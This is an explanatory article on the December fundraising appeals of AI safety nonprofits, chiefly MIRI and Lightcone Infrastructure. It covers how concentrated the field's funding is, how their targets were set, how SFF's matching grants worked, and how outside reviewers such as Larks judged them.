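# Year-end public fundraising posts by AI safety nonprofits

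## Who funds AI safety nonprofits, and why some ask the public

Some nonprofits that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, publish a long post in November or December asking ordinary readers for money. The organisation describes what it did and spent that year, what it plans to do next, and how much more money it needs. These posts usually appear on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI, and on the EA Forum. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good.

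In December 2025 two of the field's older organisations ran fundraising appeals at the same time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It spent about two decades on technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and now tries to persuade the public and governments to stop the race towards it. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, where it hosts conferences and research programmes.

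AI safety has some very rich patrons, and a reader's few hundred dollars look trivial beside their grants, so it is not obvious why either nonprofit should need donations from the public.

### A field with few funders

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, tracks who funds AI safety work in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The funders with a 2025 figure in the bulletin gave about $566 million that year, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. The true share is probably a little lower, because $85 million of Coefficient Giving's total came from a fund for global catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI. Without that fund, the share is about two thirds. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

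| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Its own research, for wealthy donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open applications |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Mostly its own research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route for AI safety work |
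| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open applications |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. If Good Ventures declines to fund a grant, the staff have to find another donor or drop it.

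The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates from 2019. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided its money, but a panel of part-time recommenders assesses applicants and software combines their judgements. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, 86% of the 2025 money went to AI. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. The two best-known funders in the field now both draw on his fortune, so funding is less diverse than the list of funders suggests.

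Funding is concentrated because a few rich people took the risk from AI seriously early, and few others have joined them since. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an earlier version of the digest posted on LessWrong in July, noted that the big funders apart from the OpenAI Foundation had all been around for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many large donors who were new to the subject. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants, made only 20 grants in 2025, down from 100 to 200 a year through 2024. It closed in August 2026 in favour of a successor.

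Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the problem. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that other donors could correct its blind spots, and admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety work more valuable. It has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to encourage its grantees to seek them.

### How Lightcone lost its funders

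In the summer of 2022, small donors had reason to think that nobody needed their money. Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, announced the end of six years of annual reviews of AI safety organisations, partly because large donors now funded the field much better than before. Larks argued that if a small donor gave to a large organisation that the big funders already backed, those funders would give less. If the big funders had turned an organisation down, there was a high chance that the small donor was wrong to like it. If the big funders had never heard of the organisation, Larks probably could not help either.

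Larks named two such funders, Open Philanthropy and FTX. Less than three months later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt, and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, shut down.

The Future Fund had been one of Lightcone's three big sources of money, along with Open Philanthropy and SFF. Lightcone Infrastructure's late-2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, explains that the Future Fund's collapse did much more damage than ending future grants. The bankrupt company's estate sued to recover what the Future Fund had paid out, and Lightcone returned around half of its grant money and spent a further 15% of it on lawyers. Tallinn and the company that runs SFF's grant rounds put up $1.7 million towards the settlement as an advance on later gifts, so Tallinn would pay only half of whatever SFF's recommenders awarded Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29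 million. SFF was already a difficult source of money for Lightcone because about half of its recommenders usually had to recuse themselves as friends of the staff.

That left Open Philanthropy, which in 2022 recommended $4.5 million in general support for Lightcone over two years. In 2023 it recommended $2.96 million, again over two years but on narrower terms. $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work.

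Then in June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes". They made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and it was not closing any whole programme. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work. Lightcone was still affected, because one of the sub-causes was building the "rationality community", the loose network of people around LessWrong, and Lightcone is at the centre of that network.

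Lightcone Infrastructure and Good Ventures have explained Good Ventures' departure differently. Lightcone told its readers that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything with "unacceptable reputational costs for Dustin Moskovitz", and its 2025 appeal attributed the absence of its old funders to "political or institutional constraints on their giving". Good Ventures said that too many causes had stretched its leaders thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. The two accounts are compatible, since a donor who must defend a grant in public will want to believe in it. But the claim about reputation is Lightcone's, and Lightcone has an interest in it because readers are more likely to give to an organisation that lost its funding for reasons unrelated to its merits.

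Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, confirmed that Good Ventures was responsible for the exit and thought that LessWrong had done a great deal of good. Rose also said that, because of the exit, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and Rose was unsure what it would have decided. This supports Lightcone's claim that the funding is no longer available, but gives less support to the suggestion that it would otherwise have continued. The 2023 exit grant also shows that Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from part of Lightcone's work before Good Ventures announced anything.

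Lightcone very roughly estimated that it could count on one sixth of the funding it had in 2022. Its annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. Rich individuals filled the gap first. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023. Lightcone then turned to the wider public, writing in late 2024 that it needed a broader community's support more than in any previous year.

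Like Lightcone, the research organisation Rethink Priorities lost support, in its case for work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, according to one reply on the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...*. But by October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, and to consider more AI policy work on the political right.

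Moskovitz's money is again connected to Lightcone, though indirectly. In July 2026 Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform modelled on SFF's process, and Manifund lists Moskovitz among the funders of the platform's first round. The grants go to other organisations, but Lightcone Commons charges a fee of up to 3% on top of them.

### How common are appeals?

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years. MIRI (2025) explained that generous gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary. No funder had publicly cut it off, but by the end of 2025 its savings had fallen below the level it wanted. Its work had also changed, and people who once paid for mathematical research might not want to pay for a bestselling book and a draft treaty. MIRI said it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work, and the appeal was partly a way to find out.

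Even one of the best-known appeals is hardly annual, and most organisations may not make regular appeals at all. In October 2024 Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, said that raising money from the effective altruist public was "quite rare at the moment", and that most organisations Chen knew got the vast majority of their money from a handful of institutions. This is a well-placed person's impression rather than a count. Chen was commenting on *Appealing to the Public* (Kaufman 2024), an essay for nonprofits deciding whether to post an appeal during the EA Forum's week on the subject. Manifund exists partly to make public fundraising easier, but Chen conceded that most of the money it moved came from regrantors, people with a budget to give away at their own discretion.

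The same discussion suggests why appeals are rare. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, thought that applying to the big funders would raise money with less effort, and proposed that organisations post those applications on the forum. Kaufman, who had raised money from such funders, doubted that this would work. An application to a funder who knows the organisation well may leave out what problem the organisation is trying to solve. It may also include details the organisation can't publish, such as a potential partner's prices or a frank opinion of another charity. A public appeal therefore has to be written almost from scratch. It also invites criticism, because asking this audience for money implies that the organisation is one of the best uses of it.

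An organisation with a secure institutional grant has little reason to go through all that. Chen still wished that more would try, especially those whose users are the potential donors, because what users will pay is some indication of how much they value the service. Lightcone Infrastructure made a similar case for asking its own readers. They know LessWrong first-hand, while a large philanthropist usually relies on a long chain of other people's opinions.

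### Why the end of the year

Tax law largely explains why these appeals come at the end of the year. American donors who itemise can deduct gifts to registered charities from their taxable income for the year in which they give, so anyone who wants a deduction for 2025 has to give by 31 December. Lightcone mentions the deduction in the first footnote of its 2024 appeal, and has arranged for donors in Germany and Switzerland to get one too.

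Budgets also run to the end of the year. MIRI based its target on the savings it expected to have on 31 December and its planned spending for the following year, and it closed its fundraiser at midnight that day. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million of gifts received before the deadline. The large funders' timetable is probably another reason to ask in December. SFF tends to announce its grants between September and November, so by December applicants know how much they need to raise elsewhere. Many people also decide on their giving for the year in December, which gives charities a further reason to ask then.

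### The money expected from Anthropic

The appeals of December 2026 come weeks after Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, began trading on the stock market on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is more than sixty times what Manifund's listed funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Some of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, so AI safety nonprofits have more reason than most to hope for some of this money.

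It is unclear how much of this money will reach AI safety nonprofits, or when. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided on recipients, amounts or dates, and they may have to hold their shares for up to a year. Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. But it has published no timetable for spending that money, and AI safety may not be the fund's main purpose. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that Anthropic means to keep much of its safety research inside the company and sees the fund as a way to enable other kinds of giving. The only use Anthropic has named for the fund is help with AI's effects on jobs.

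The employees seem likely to give sooner. About half of them are in a scheme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for every one they pledge to charity, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged some $23 billion in stock. However, most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which runs to the middle of May 2027 unless the company's first-quarter results end it sooner, so many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before the spring. Even then, much of the stock may sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no duty to pay out in any given year. Some organisations will not want the money. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees.

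A nonprofit that has salaries to pay in January 2027 still has to find most of the money somewhere else.

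## What an appeal discloses and how its target is calculated

American charities must make only limited information public, not everything a sensible donor would want to know, so a nonprofit writing an appeal decides how much more to reveal. In the October 2024 essay on whether to post an appeal, Kaufman also proposed a standard for what to include in one.

Kaufman most wanted an organisation to explain what it would do with the extra money, to point to concrete accomplishments, and to describe its finances, including how much cash it holds and how long that will last. It would also help to know the main risks, which other groups work on the same problem, and how a reader could tell a year later whether the organisation had succeeded. Kaufman would expect more from older projects and those seeking larger sums.

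The model for this is a company going public. A start-up first raises money from a few investors who know the founders and accept that they may lose everything. Before it can sell shares to strangers, it has to publish detailed accounts, its risks and its plans for the money. A young nonprofit likewise begins with a few funders who can meet the staff and judge them as people. Once it appeals to dozens of forum readers, who can't all book a call with the director, they have to rely on its written record. Kaufman did not want to regulate charities like listed companies, but thought they needed the discipline of disclosure, because a charity can drift away from its purpose for years without losing customers. Even if most readers never check the figures, a few dedicated ones can, and can publish what they find.

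Kaufman's request about the extra money is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a nonprofit has already paid for its best project and wants $500,000 for a second, less promising one. If its appeal describes the first project, donors will pay for the second while believing they are paying for the first. Work that an organisation would cut only if its funding collapsed is a poor guide to what an extra dollar buys. An honest appeal therefore has to focus on the organisation's less impressive plans, which is a bad way to raise money.

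Some appeals separate the baseline budget from the cost of expanding. Forethought, a nonprofit that researches how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, did this in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It already had enough for its baseline budget until mid-December 2026, so readers could see that a gift would pay for growth. It wanted $3.9 million to expand, partly to do more work on how AI could enable coups.

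### MIRI's two-year rule

MIRI (2025) aims to hold two years' spending in reserve. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it wanted $16 million. If it raised nothing, it would have $10 million on 31 December 2025, $6 million short of its target. It hoped to cover the shortfall with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF.

The same rule explains why MIRI held no fundraiser the year before. It had planned one, but found that it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

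Because the rule covers two years, every extra dollar in the annual budget adds two dollars to the target. The budget was also very uncertain, since MIRI's $8 million was the median of projections that ran to $10 million and above. MIRI expected to have spent $7.1 million in 2025.

| Annual spending | Two years' worth | Gap after $10M in reserves |
|---|---|---|
| $7.1M (2025 spending) | $14.2M | $4.2M |
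| $8M (median projection for 2026) | $16M | $6M |
| $10M (towards the top of the range) | $20M | $10M |

So about $4.2 million of the target would have kept MIRI at its current size with two years of runway, and the other $1.8 million was for planned growth. The bottom row also matches MIRI's "stretch target" of $10 million, which it said would let it hire and experiment much faster while keeping two years of runway.

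MIRI's reserves would have lasted 15 months at its planned rate of spending without any donations, so it was in no danger of closing. It wanted more money so that it could hire with confidence, start multi-year projects, and spend less time fundraising. Those are good reasons, and Lightcone's experience after FTX shows what can happen to an organisation without a cushion. But MIRI also told donors that the next few years might be especially important, and much of the money it was asking for would go unspent for at least the first of those years.

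MIRI answers Kaufman's financial questions fairly well in its appeal. It split its projected 2026 budget into $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and staff account for about two thirds of the total. It also volunteered that its bestselling book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, which readers would probably not have guessed.

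MIRI was less exact about what the extra money would do. It named some jobs it wanted to fill on its communications team, such as someone to measure which arguments work on the public. But it was unsure whether it would hire one or two people for that team or many more, partly because it lacked money. The median budget included $600,000 to $1 million for new staff across the organisation. A donor could not tell what the stretch target's additional $4 million would buy, beyond more hiring and "a wide variety of experiments". Most of the appeal concerned the book and the governance team's reports, both of which MIRI had already paid for.

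### The request for MIRI's past record

Arepo, a regular commenter on the EA Forum, asked MIRI for a concrete list of its outputs and its budget over the last several years. Arepo believed that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear of spreading dangerous information. Arepo thought this might be acceptable to a large private donor but was a poor basis for raising substantial sums from the public. Arepo suggested that MIRI describe the projects it could safely disclose and say what they had cost. For any that were too dangerous to describe, it could give the kind of work, the hours spent and whether the project was still running.

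Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that MIRI did not publish exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. He said secrecy was not the reason, although MIRI had kept its research private by default for years. Some donors are happy to fund this approach, but others want to buy a known product, and Sabien said they should give MIRI less.

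Arepo was not satisfied and asked which projects had succeeded, which had failed and what they had cost. Many other organisations change course often and still have to answer such questions. Sabien, now giving a personal opinion, counted the book and MIRI's older theoretical research on agency as clear successes. Sabien thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Sabien could offer little help in predicting how future projects would go, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

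The appeal itself met part of the request. It covered the outputs of 2025 at length and, according to a footnote, annual spending from 2019 to 2024 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. It did not include spending for each year or the cost of any project. Readers can therefore tell that MIRI spent the most in the year its failed research push began, but not how much went into the push.

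Sabien's defence is reasonable but incomplete. An organisation that makes long-shot bets will have many failures. Donors who want predictable results should give elsewhere, but those who like long shots need the full list even more, because the only way to judge such an organisation is to look at all its bets and what they cost. Under Kaufman's sliding scale, a 25-year-old organisation asking for $6 million should expect donors to ask for that list.

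### Lightcone's accounts and its three thresholds

Lightcone Infrastructure had much less money in hand, with less than a month of runway when it published its appeal in December 2025. Its accounts are also harder to follow than MIRI's, because Lighthaven earns a lot of money and costs slightly more than it earns.

| Lightcone in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1M of mortgage interest | $3.6M |
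| Less Lighthaven's revenue | −$3.2M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7M |
| Mortgage interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0M |
| **Paid for by donations** | **$3.1M** |

Lightcone had put off the 2024 interest payment because of the disruption after FTX's collapse. Its previous fundraiser sought $3 million, enough to make both years' payments, and raised just over $2 million. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 meant it didn't have to borrow the rest. Without the one-off deferred payment, the same operations need about $2.1 million a year from donors, which Lightcone rounded to $2 million for 2026.

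That estimate depends heavily on the venue. MATS, a research training programme that had brought in about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's 2025 revenue, was moving to its own premises. Lightcone still expected the venue's revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. If revenue instead fell by a tenth, Lightcone would need another $320,000 from donors. Lightcone had also applied for a property tax exemption that could cut Lighthaven's costs by about $300,000.

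Lightcone set a target of $3 million and told readers what would happen at lower totals. Below $1.4 million, unless it had firm promises of more, it expected to shut down, start selling Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's archive. At $1.4 million it could survive by mortgaging a property it owns next door, which would cost around $70,000 a year in interest and some lost income. At $2 million it could carry on as before, which Lightcone took to include at least one more major project and one or two new hires. The last million would pay for projects such as AI tools for LessWrong's readers, better ways for donors to coordinate their grants, and perhaps video production, and would leave Lightcone with some savings at the end of the year.

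This comes closer to what Kaufman asked for, because it shows readers that the use of an additional dollar depends on how much has already been raised. Just below $1.4 million it might help to keep LessWrong running, and above $2 million it would go to new projects and savings. But donors could not know the final total in advance, so they could not know which of these they were funding. One reader of Lightcone's previous appeal had raised a related concern, calling LessWrong a clear success but an "unclear user of the marginal dollar" because some of the new features might make the site worse. That reader became more optimistic after Lightcone gave more detail.

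The two organisations' targets are not comparable because they are calculated differently. Lightcone would have asked for nearly $4 million if it had followed MIRI's two-year rule. MIRI had $10 million in reserves and a budget of $8 million, so it would have had no funding gap if it had asked only for enough to get through the next year.

### How the matching grants worked

Both appeals advertised matching money from SFF, whose scheme was new in 2025. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules (the "S-Process" is how SFF combines its recommenders' judgements). An applicant chooses the matching rate, the deadline and how much of its grant to take as a match. SFF's software then calculates how much more good the grant would do if it also brought in outside donations, and raises the applicant's score accordingly. A nonprofit that agrees to a match can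 therefore expect a larger grant. If it raises less than the full amount, SFF still matches what it raised, provided the total is above a small minimum.

MIRI's match was 1:1 on the first $1.6 million, so a gift of $1,000 could bring in another $1,000. Lightcone's was 12.5% on the first $2.6 million, so the same gift would bring in another $125. The most Lightcone could collect from the match was $325,000.

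Lightcone had originally applied for a rate of 25%, but Tallinn was still withholding half of its SFF awards because of the FTX settlement, which cut the rate to 12.5%. The limit follows from the $500,000 pledge and earlier $150,000 advance listed in SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). At 25 cents on the dollar, Lightcone would need $2.6 million in donations to earn the whole $650,000, of which it would receive half. The other half still helps Lightcone because it counts towards the $1.29 million that Tallinn means to withhold. Lightcone expected that a fully successful fundraiser would bring it close to receiving its SFF awards in full again.

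MIRI's $1.6 million has the same two parts, a pledge of $1,392,000 and an advance of $215,000.

A match also suggests to donors that someone has looked closely at the organisation, so it helps to know who did. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were recommenders in SFF's 2025 round. However, they sat on the main panel, which accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's award, and the rest came from a separate panel of three. Lightcone also describes SFF as strict about recusals. SFF warns that its system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so an award does not mean that the recommenders agreed.

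### Whether a match changes what a gift achieves

Kaufman has argued for years that most matching offers mislead donors. In *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* (2017), Kaufman called an action "counterfactual" if the person would not have done it otherwise. Ordinary matching does not meet this definition, because the charity usually gets the matching money whatever the small donors do. Kaufman wrote in *Participating in Donation Matching* that offers to match gifts to a specific charity almost never meet it.

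*The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* gives an example in which the match is worse than useless. A foundation finds a charity that needs $5 million. It offers to match small donors 1:1 up to $2.5 million, but plans to make up any shortfall afterwards. If small donors give nothing, the foundation pays $5 million. If they give $1 million, the foundation pays $1 million in matching and $3 million to close the gap. The charity gets $5 million either way, and the small donors' gifts save the foundation $1 million. Up to the limit, each dollar they give leads the foundation to give one dollar less, which is complete funging.

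A charity can guard against this. When GiveWell ran a match in 2020, it looked at the matching donors' past giving, told them it wanted only money they would not otherwise have given, and refused to keep any money that other supporters had not matched. In *GiveWell Donation Matching*, Kaufman thought this was much better than the usual practice but still relied too much on the donors' word.

SFF's match for MIRI was more real than most. MIRI told readers that it would receive the money only if donors matched it, and a part-time SFF employee confirmed on LessWrong that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. The employee also guessed that SFF would have given MIRI less if it hadn't asked for a match, "but not a lot less". So it seems MIRI would have received most of the money even without a match. By December, however, the money already depended on donations, so a donor could reasonably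 think their gift might unlock some of it.

Even a real match adds no money to AI safety as a whole, because Tallinn could have given the same dollars to another charity. The match is a benefit only to someone who thinks MIRI would use them better. SFF and the donors may also both take credit for the same money. SFF's software treats outside donations as a benefit of its pledge, even though SFF's rules allow a charity to count gifts that donors had already promised. The donors treat SFF's money as a benefit of their gifts. If each side gives $1,000, MIRI receives $2,000, and each side may believe it was responsible for the full amount.

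According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $1,802,437, which was $202,437 more than the $1.6 million matching limit. MIRI would still have received the full match if any one gift smaller than that excess had been missing. In hindsight, a $1,000 gift therefore added only $1,000 to MIRI's funds, while a $500,000 gift would also have brought in about $298,000 of the match.

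Donors could not have known this at the time. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, and the total grew as posted cheques, employers' contributions and other late donations came in. In December, donors should have multiplied the value of the match by the chance that MIRI would fall short of the limit without their gift. A donor who put that chance at 50% should have counted on 50 cents of matching money for each dollar, and one who was sure that MIRI would reach the limit anyway should have ignored the match.

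Lightcone's donors had less reason to worry about passing the match's limit. Lightcone Infrastructure's every.org donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), shows $1,457,155 raised, so the match would have run out only if gifts through other channels had added $1.1 million. But at 12.5%, the match was too small to change many donors' decisions.

MIRI's fundraiser ended a little like the foundation example. In January an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the $6 million target. If that donor would have closed a gap of any size, each matched dollar given in December and the dollar it brought from SFF together reduced the donor's gift by two dollars without increasing MIRI's total. But the donor approached MIRI only after the fundraiser had closed, and until then MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 looking for the money.

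## How outsiders have checked the claims

A reader can check the arithmetic in an appeal much more easily than whether the work did any good, because the organisation usually supplies both the evidence and the method of judging it.

Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted one such estimate in its December 2025 appeal. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people what had influenced them, mostly people it had invited because it thought their work on global catastrophic risks was especially promising. For each project, Lightcone divided the number of people who put it among their top four influences by the project's spending over the roughly three years the survey covered. The spending column below is worked back from Lightcone's results.

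| Project | Mentions | Implied spending | Mentions per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $8.1M | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | 125 | $19.5M | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $18.0M | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $19.4M | 3.6 |

Lightcone called this comparison an abuse of numbers and concluded only that it was competitive with the best projects. Even its first place in the table is doubtful, because Open Philanthropy rounded its counts to the nearest five. Lightcone's 55 is the sum of two rounded counts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 60, and at 50 Lightcone falls behind 80,000 Hours. The survey also covers only 2020 to early 2023, and Lightcone left out the cost of building Lighthaven, so donors can't use the table to judge the venue, which had become Lightcone's largest expense by 2025.

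Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, thought the method broadly sensible and the sample large enough, but had two bigger worries. The first was that the survey measures harm poorly. It went to people already doing promising work, who were unlikely to include anyone LessWrong had put off AI safety. Open Philanthropy asked about negative influences, but Rose doubted that the answers captured much.

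Rose also worried about how much an additional dollar would achieve, since users write most of what appears on LessWrong and the site might keep much of its value on a smaller budget. Rose guessed that its returns diminish more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, but called that number "very made-up". On the other side, Rose noted that Lightcone had little slack and that thoughtful design can improve online discussion. But if Rose's guess is even roughly right, a lead of 0.4 mentions per $1 million doesn't show how much another $1 million would achieve.

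Lightcone's newer estimates are even shakier. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, got about 10 million page views on a website that Lightcone built. Buying that many views through advertising at $2 a click would have cost $20 million. But Lightcone also calculated that the site would have earned only about $20,000 by carrying adverts. The two valuations differ by a factor of about 1,000, and neither measures whether reading *AI 2027* improved anyone's decisions.

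The estimate for Lighthaven is better because it uses other people's valuations. Lightcone asked some clients for the most they would pay for the venue, then set the price halfway between that and its own extra cost. On average, the clients' maximum was twice the cost, so the venue was worth about a third more to them than they paid. Adding a third to the $3.1 million of event revenue in 2025 gives $4.1 million of value, against costs of $3.6 million. Clients had a reason to name a low maximum, so the true figure may be higher. But the calculation assumes that the clients' own work is worth funding, which is what a donor would want to know.

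### How Larks compared the organisations

Larks, a donor with a background in institutional investment, tried to check claims across the whole field, publishing a review of AI safety organisations every December from 2016 to 2021. Others had assessed single organisations, but Larks had not seen anyone compare them.

Larks first read what each organisation had published from the previous December through November. Larks judged how much each paper added, and gave less credit to those that ordinary AI researchers would have written without any concern for safety. Larks then compared the year's output with the year's spending to estimate roughly what the organisation achieved per dollar. Finally, Larks divided cash and promised grants by the next year's budget, and considered donations less urgent for an organisation with five years of funding, even if its work was good.

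Larks compared the job to GiveWell's work on global health charities and to a securities analyst's work studying companies for investors. The GiveWell comparison makes the method sound a little more rigorous than it is, because GiveWell can estimate what it costs to save a life, but nobody can measure how much a paper on decision theory reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Larks admitted this from the start, and in the second year conceded another failure to "reduce charity selection to a science".

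The analyst is the better comparison because an analyst works mostly from public information, compares rival firms, and cares more about results than about how clever the founder seems. Larks worried that funders who back brilliant individuals end up favouring good talkers and their own friends. Like Kaufman, Larks compared charities to start-ups, which should ask strangers for money only once they have a record to inspect.

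Larks also judged reserves as an investor would. Charities like to hold reserves, but unspent money does no good in the meantime, and it frees an organisation from having to persuade donors that it is still useful. By 2021 Larks was sceptical of any charity that said it needed much more than 18 months of funding. By that standard, the funding gap in MIRI's 2025 appeal would have been $2 million instead of $6 million, because 18 months of its $8 million annual budget is $12 million and it already expected to have $10 million. Lightcone, with less than a month of runway, would easily have met the standard.

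The method's largest weakness is that it mostly counted papers. Larks left out most outreach because it is hard to know who deserves credit for a change in opinion, and also believed that campaigning to the general public about AI policy probably did more harm than good. That was defensible in 2016, when the organisations under review mainly did research. Today the same method would give MIRI no credit, and perhaps a penalty, for the campaign that is now its main work. Lightcone, which mostly provides places for other people to write and meet, would get almost no credit.

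### What the reviews concluded about MIRI

MIRI, which spent about $1.75 million in 2016, did well in the first review. Larks was very impressed by its paper *Logical Induction*, which showed how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Larks was more confident that the work of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which spent about $1.4 million, would prove useful, since AI might develop in a way that made MIRI's theories irrelevant. But Larks believed nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI did not. Larks gave to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and made a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

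In 2017 MIRI spent $1.9 million and published less of note. It pointed Larks to results on its research forum, but Larks would not give full credit until MIRI wrote them up as papers that outsiders could assess. That year Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million, largely because one reviewer admired *Logical Induction*. Larks had already credited MIRI for that paper in 2016 and would not count it again. MIRI still received one of Larks's two main donations.

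In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks accepted that some AI safety research might also help people build dangerous systems, and that donors should not push researchers to publish it. But Larks argued that outsiders cannot tell an organisation with dangerous secrets from one that has produced nothing, or one that is secretive because it enjoys feeling important. Larks considered some solutions, such as having large donors inspect the work in confidence and vouch for it, but MIRI had not told Larks of any such arrangement.

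After years of giving to MIRI, Larks stopped, mainly over disclosure. Larks also mentioned MIRI's large reserves and its budget, which was to reach about $4.8 million in 2019. Larks gave instead to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Larks did not apply the point about reserves very consistently. MIRI had enough to cover about a year and a half of spending and CHAI had enough for about two years, so MIRI had the better claim by Larks's own measure of urgency.

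Larks's caution turned out well. In December 2020 MIRI said that the research programme it had begun in 2017, much of it secret, had been a disappointment and that it was winding the work down. Larks had given the programme little credit and so had little to revise in his assessment. A donor who took MIRI's word in 2018 would have paid for work that MIRI later abandoned. This is one case, and a secret programme might equally have succeeded, but it is a good argument for funding only work that donors can see. It also supports Arepo's request, seven years later, for a list of MIRI's projects and what they had cost.

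By 2021 MIRI was not fundraising at all, and it was not the only organisation with plenty of money.

| Organisation | Planned spending, 2022 | Cash and pledges | Approximate runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1.75M | $11M | 6 years |
| MIRI | $6M | $30M | 5 years |
| 80,000 Hours | $3.6M | $6.6M | 1.8 years |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 years |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2M | $2.4M | 1.2 years |
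| AI Safety Support | $650,000 | $440,000 | 0.7 years |

Larks concluded that many of the groups doing the best research were poor choices for donors. Some were companies, some already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for anyone to judge them. Larks instead gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individual researchers whom ordinary donors would struggle to find.

Larks's decision to give to the fund is hard to reconcile with the refusal to fund MIRI. Larks had just criticised the fund for poor disclosure, because its website was about eight months out of date and omitted some 55 grants worth $3.5 million. But the fund's managers had shown Larks drafts describing their recent work, which Larks found adequate. Larks also estimated that 85% of the fund's money had gone to grants Larks would have made. That may have been enough reason for Larks to give. But readers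 had not seen the drafts, so they had to rely on Larks's judgment of them, a kind of trust Larks had declined to give MIRI.

### Bias and conflicts of interest

Each review ended with Larks's own donations, written in rot13 to discourage readers from simply copying them. Rot13 is a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. A free tool can decode it in seconds, but readers wouldn't see the donations by accident, so they could form their own view of the evidence before finding out what Larks had decided.

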